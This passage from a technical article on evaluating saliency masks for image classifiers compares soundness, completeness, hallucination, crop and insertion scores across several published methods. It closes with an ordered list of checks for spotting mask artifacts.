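Here the TV penalty produced most of the gain in soundness, and adding the grid raised it only from 0.70 to 0.75. On Imagenette the grid raised soundness from 0.58 to 0.84 with the same TV weight. The classifiers, labels and thresholds differ, so neither result shows which remedy is stronger in general. The grid's cells are also only 4 pixels wide, half the width of Fong and Vedaldi's. Gupta and colleagues describe the loss of completeness as slight, which fits Imagenette but not this table, where the two remedies together lower completeness by 0.26.

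Smoothing helped less on the small pictures of CIFAR-10. Gupta and colleagues considered all ten labels, set ε₂ to 0.1, and averaged g over masks that kept between 20% and 60% of the pixels. Without a TV penalty, soundness was 0.10, the lowest possible score because g can't exceed 1. For nearly every picture, the search could find masks that made the classifier almost certain of at least one wrong label. With a TV weight of 0.1, the strongest they tried, soundness rose only to 0.19, which corresponds to a g of about 0.5 for the worst label.

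None of these comparisons includes a variant with jitter, so they don't show how jitter affects soundness. Clipped gradients almost never produced a wrong label in Wagner and colleagues' tests, but those tests counted successful searches, so the result isn't comparable with a soundness score.

### How to score well on soundness without earning it

Phang and colleagues' masking network produces one mask per picture, and the comparison uses that mask for every label. A mask that shows a bird doesn't make "frog" more likely, so the method looks sound even though it never produced a mask to justify "frog". Gupta and colleagues call this cheating, though it can happen unintentionally. When they made their own method reuse one mask for all labels, its soundness rose considerably and its completeness didn't fall.

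They suggest detecting this by checking the lowest completeness among the wrong labels that still have a probability of at least 0.01. A method that does not tailor its mask to each label does badly on this measure. In photographs of elephants and zebras, for instance, Phang and colleagues' masks were identical for both labels and contained both animals, while Gupta and colleagues' method produced a different mask for each label.

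Dabkowski and Gal's soundness of 0.82 may have a similar origin. They trained their masking network to return an empty mask for a false label. For example, it produces no mask for "Irish setter" when the picture contains no setter. This is sensible behaviour and shows that the network detects when a class is absent, but it doesn't show that the masks for present classes are free of artifacts.

Reusing a mask shows a more basic limit of the test, which is that an artifact can score well. Suppose the mask for "bird" consists mainly of speckle that happens to raise the score for "bird". Soundness is high as long as the speckle doesn't raise the score for any other label. The test therefore gives a reason to distrust a search that can justify any label, but it can't show that an individual mask is free of artifacts. Even the random map scored 0.69, though it contains no information about the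 classifier.

Soundness can also penalize a correct explanation. If a picture shows an elephant and a zebra and the classifier is almost certain of "elephant", a mask that isolates the zebra should raise the probability of "zebra", because the elephant no longer competes with it in the softmax. That rise counts as a failure under the soundness score. The same may apply to the desktop computer, if there really was one on the desk. Gupta and colleagues leave open how to handle pictures with several valid labels.

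### Looking for edges that the masking added

Kolek and colleagues' hallucination score measures artifacts in the masked picture itself by counting new edge pixels relative to those in the original. At a score of around 0.01, very few artificial edges are visible.

In the comparison on 500 photographs, free masks had extremely high scores, while the smooth masks of Fong and colleagues scored almost zero. ShearletX and WaveletX, which mask wave-like components of the picture, had somewhat higher average scores than the smooth masks, but their highest scores were far lower than those of the free masks. Kolek and colleagues found the same pattern with a second network, and when the smooth masks kept 5% or 10% of the picture instead of 20%.

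The score would detect marks like those in the sky around the maypole. It could easily miss the mask that made the tabby-cat classifier fail, because changes too faint for a person to see may not register as edges. Almost any smooth mask also scores low, whether it covers the object or an irrelevant patch of wall.

Kolek and colleagues combine the hallucination score with a measure of how economical a mask is:

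CP = (retained class probability) / (retained image information)

Both quantities are expressed as fractions of their values for the original picture. One version measures information as the exponential of the entropy of the squared pixel values, which indicates how many pixels the brightness is effectively spread over. If a mask keeps ten of a picture's 100 equally bright pixels, the masked picture retains a tenth of the information. If it also retains 90% of the class probability, its score is 0.9/0.1 = 9.

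Free masks may have come first on this version because the formula gives the same entropy whether the ten pixels form an eye or are scattered over the picture, so the score doesn't penalize speckle. Kolek and colleagues reject the free masks because of their artificial edges. Among the remaining methods, ShearletX had the best CP scores on all three measures of information. It therefore combines fine detail with few new edges, but these scores don't show whether the same search could also justify a wrong label.

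### Does the region still matter when the mask changes?

If a mask marks evidence, hiding the same region by other means should also destroy the prediction. Fong and Vedaldi's masks passed this test with three kinds of replacement, but the test used blurred, binary copies of the masks.

Making a mask binary exposes half-transparent patterns, but blurring it first can repair a bad mask before the test. In the earlier linear example, the free mask hides the whole object and half of the background pixels. A Gaussian blur with a width of 5 pixels turns the speckle into an almost even, about half-hidden background, while most of the object stays fully hidden. A threshold between these two levels leaves little more than the object hidden. The simplified mask then passes, although 90% of the original mask's effect came from the background. This matters less for Fong and Vedaldi's masks, which were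 already smooth.

They also tested their masks by drawing the tightest box around the strongest part of a map, blurring everything inside it, and looking for the smallest box that suppressed the class by a given amount. Their masks gave the smallest boxes on average at suppression levels from 80% to 99%. In a picture of a truck, blurring a box around the rear bumper, which another saliency method had highlighted, raised the truck's probability from 0.717 to 0.850. Blurring a box based on their mask lowered the probability sharply.

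Dabkowski and Gal do the opposite and keep only the box. They crop the picture to the tightest rectangle that contains the whole salient region, stretch it to the classifier's input size, and calculate

s = log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p)

where a is the crop's share of the picture and p is the probability of the class on the crop. Lower is better. If a crop of a quarter of the picture gives a probability of 0.9, the score is −1.28, compared with 0.11 if it takes the whole picture to reach that probability. With GoogLeNet, their masking network scored 0.318, close to the 0.284 of boxes that people had drawn around the objects. A box in the centre scored 0.645 and the whole picture 1.366.

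Cropping leaves no masked pixels for the classifier to respond to, so a pattern of holes can't influence the result. Speckle far from the object can still worsen the score because the box has to grow to include it, but speckle on or near the object doesn't, since the crop restores everything between the dots. A good score therefore supports the claim that the box contains enough evidence, but gives no information about the mask's shape within it. Cropping also changes the object's size and proportions, and when the evidence is in two distant places, the box has to include everything between them.

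Moving the finished mask by one pixel tests its shape more directly. In the linear example, the free mask lowers the score by 105.4 before the shift. Afterward, its speckle no longer lines up with the positive background pixels, so it lowers the score by only about 10, nearly all of it from the object. The shift has little effect on a mask that hides only the object, which lowers the score by 9.8 instead of 10.

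The shift check fails to detect coarser artifacts. If the background contributions come in clumps of 8 × 8 pixels, the background still lowers the score by about 83 after the shift. The check also wrongly flags thin evidence as an artifact, because a mask fitted to a wire one pixel wide no longer covers any of the wire after a sideways shift.

### Why the usual scores favour rough masks

Researchers often use an insertion test to compare saliency maps, measuring g for the label the classifier predicted. Gupta and colleagues used this test, the deletion test, and Dabkowski and Gal's crop score on Imagenette.

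| Map | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Crop score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.74 | 0.50 | −0.90 |
| Without enlargement | 0.77 | 0.49 | −1.18 |
| A tenth of the TV weight | 0.80 | 0.45 | −1.01 |
| Random map | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.35 |
| Blob at the centre | 0.74 | 0.66 | −0.97 |

All three scores favour the less smoothed variants, which had much lower soundness. Insertion favours them because it measures nearly the same thing the search optimizes. An unrestricted search can also choose any smooth mask, so a smoothness limit can never improve the best attainable score. An artifact that raises the class probability counts as a success in both the search and the test.

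The bias varies in strength. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, masks without a TV penalty again had better insertion scores, by as much as 0.92 to 0.67 with a ResNet-18 on ImageNet. But masks with the penalty had a better (lower) crop score on ImageNet, at 0.15 compared with 0.32. On CIFAR-10, the crop score was 0.22 for both kinds of mask and for random maps, so it couldn't distinguish them.

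The deletion results are hard to interpret on any of these datasets. On Imagenette, a random map beat the full method. Removing random pixels covers the picture with grey dots, which probably disturb the classifier wherever they fall. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the deletion score provides little signal here.

The blob at the centre did as well as the full method on insertion, although it ignores the picture. ImageNet photographs usually have the object in the middle, which could explain this. To check, Gupta and colleagues cut a 180 × 180 corner from each picture and enlarged it. The blob's completeness fell from 0.64 to 0.50 and its soundness from 0.71 to 0.54, while the full method scored 0.76 and 0.84. On insertion, the blob still scored 0.62, close to the full method's 0.64.

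Insertion and deletion also require a complete ranking of the pixels, which a nearly binary mask doesn't provide. If thousands of pixels have the value 1, the program has to break the ties somehow, and Gupta and colleagues found that this left odd horizontal lines in some masked pictures. Kolek and colleagues had a similar problem with ShearletX, whose insertion curve rose quickly at first, then collapsed when the program began adding coefficients that the mask had not ranked.

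### Scores that are too high

An unusually good score can be a warning. Sagemüller and Verdier score each of their mask sequences by the class probability averaged over the sequence. In one version, the search builds two sequences at once, one meant to preserve the class and the other to destroy it, and keeps them similar.

If the two sequences of masked pictures were identical, their scores would add up to exactly 1 whatever the classifier did, because the second score is 1 minus the average probability. A high combined score therefore means that two similar sequences receive opposite answers. This can happen when the masks differ by one decisive piece of evidence, but small differences with large effects are also typical of adversarial examples.

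The cluster of very high scores that vanished at a filter width of 5 pixels came from this version. The share of maps whose highest point lay on the labelled object kept rising until a width of 7. The difference between 5 and 7 may be chance, because there were so few pictures, or some artifacts may remain after the cluster has gone.

At a width of 7, the maps pointed to the object in 48.3% of cases. Grad-CAM, a popular method based on the activity of a late network layer, did so in 48.9%. On 1,000 photographs, Sagemüller and Verdier's best variant reached 49.3% and Grad-CAM 57.1%. So removing the suspicious scores made the masks better at finding objects, but not better than Grad-CAM, which doesn't optimize masks.

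This test needs many pictures, because a single high score can't form a cluster. High scores might also come from a classifier with compact, decisive evidence. Checking whether the scores disappear with slight smoothing helps to distinguish artifacts from such evidence, except when the evidence is as fine as the artifacts.

### Pictures with a known answer

The advantage of the linear example over all these tests is that the evidence is known in advance. A researcher can do something similar with a real network by training it on pictures in which a planted mark determines the label and nothing else predicts it. The share of the mask that falls outside the mark then directly estimates how much of the mask is artifact.

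Gupta and colleagues mention BAM, a benchmark that pastes objects from one photograph collection into scenes from another. If the objects are independent of the scenes, they don't help a classifier predict the scene, so a mask that highlights them is suspect. Such tests are limited because their results apply only to the specially trained network. A planted mark is also likely to be more compact and distinct than natural evidence, so a method that heavily smooths its masks may find the mark easily but miss thin structures such as the wires of a fence.

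A network with random weights is another known case, because it has learned nothing about its classes. Gupta and colleagues randomized the last layer of a ResNet-18 and found that their masks became less coherent. This check can expose a method that traces the object's outline regardless of the classifier, but not speckle, which depends on the weights and so changes with them.

### An order for the checks

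It makes sense to begin with checks that need only a few runs of the classifier, since they can rule out a mask before anyone starts another search.

1. Round every mask value to 0 or 1, without blurring, and run the classifier again. If a deletion mask no longer lowers the score, it was relying on half-transparent pixels and doesn't identify a region.
2. Shift the rounded mask by a pixel or two, then place the same shape at random positions. The effect should survive the small shift and mostly disappear at the random positions. If the mask follows a thin structure, the small shift is not a fair test.
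3. Replace the hidden pixels with a different colour, a blurred copy and parts of other photographs, and repeat the test with a box around the region. A mask that works with only one replacement probably depends on it.
4. Search for masks that justify wrong labels, with exactly the same settings. The second most probable label is a practical choice, along with one that is clearly absent. Gupta and colleagues' search takes 2,000 steps with ten replacement pictures each, or 20,000 masked pictures per label, so testing all 1,000 ImageNet labels is rarely realistic.
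5. Run the method on about a hundred pictures at several levels of smoothing. A group of very high scores that vanishes with slightly more smoothing suggests that the original setting was too weak.
6. If the method will support important decisions, test it on a network with planted evidence of about the same size and contrast as the evidence it is supposed to find.
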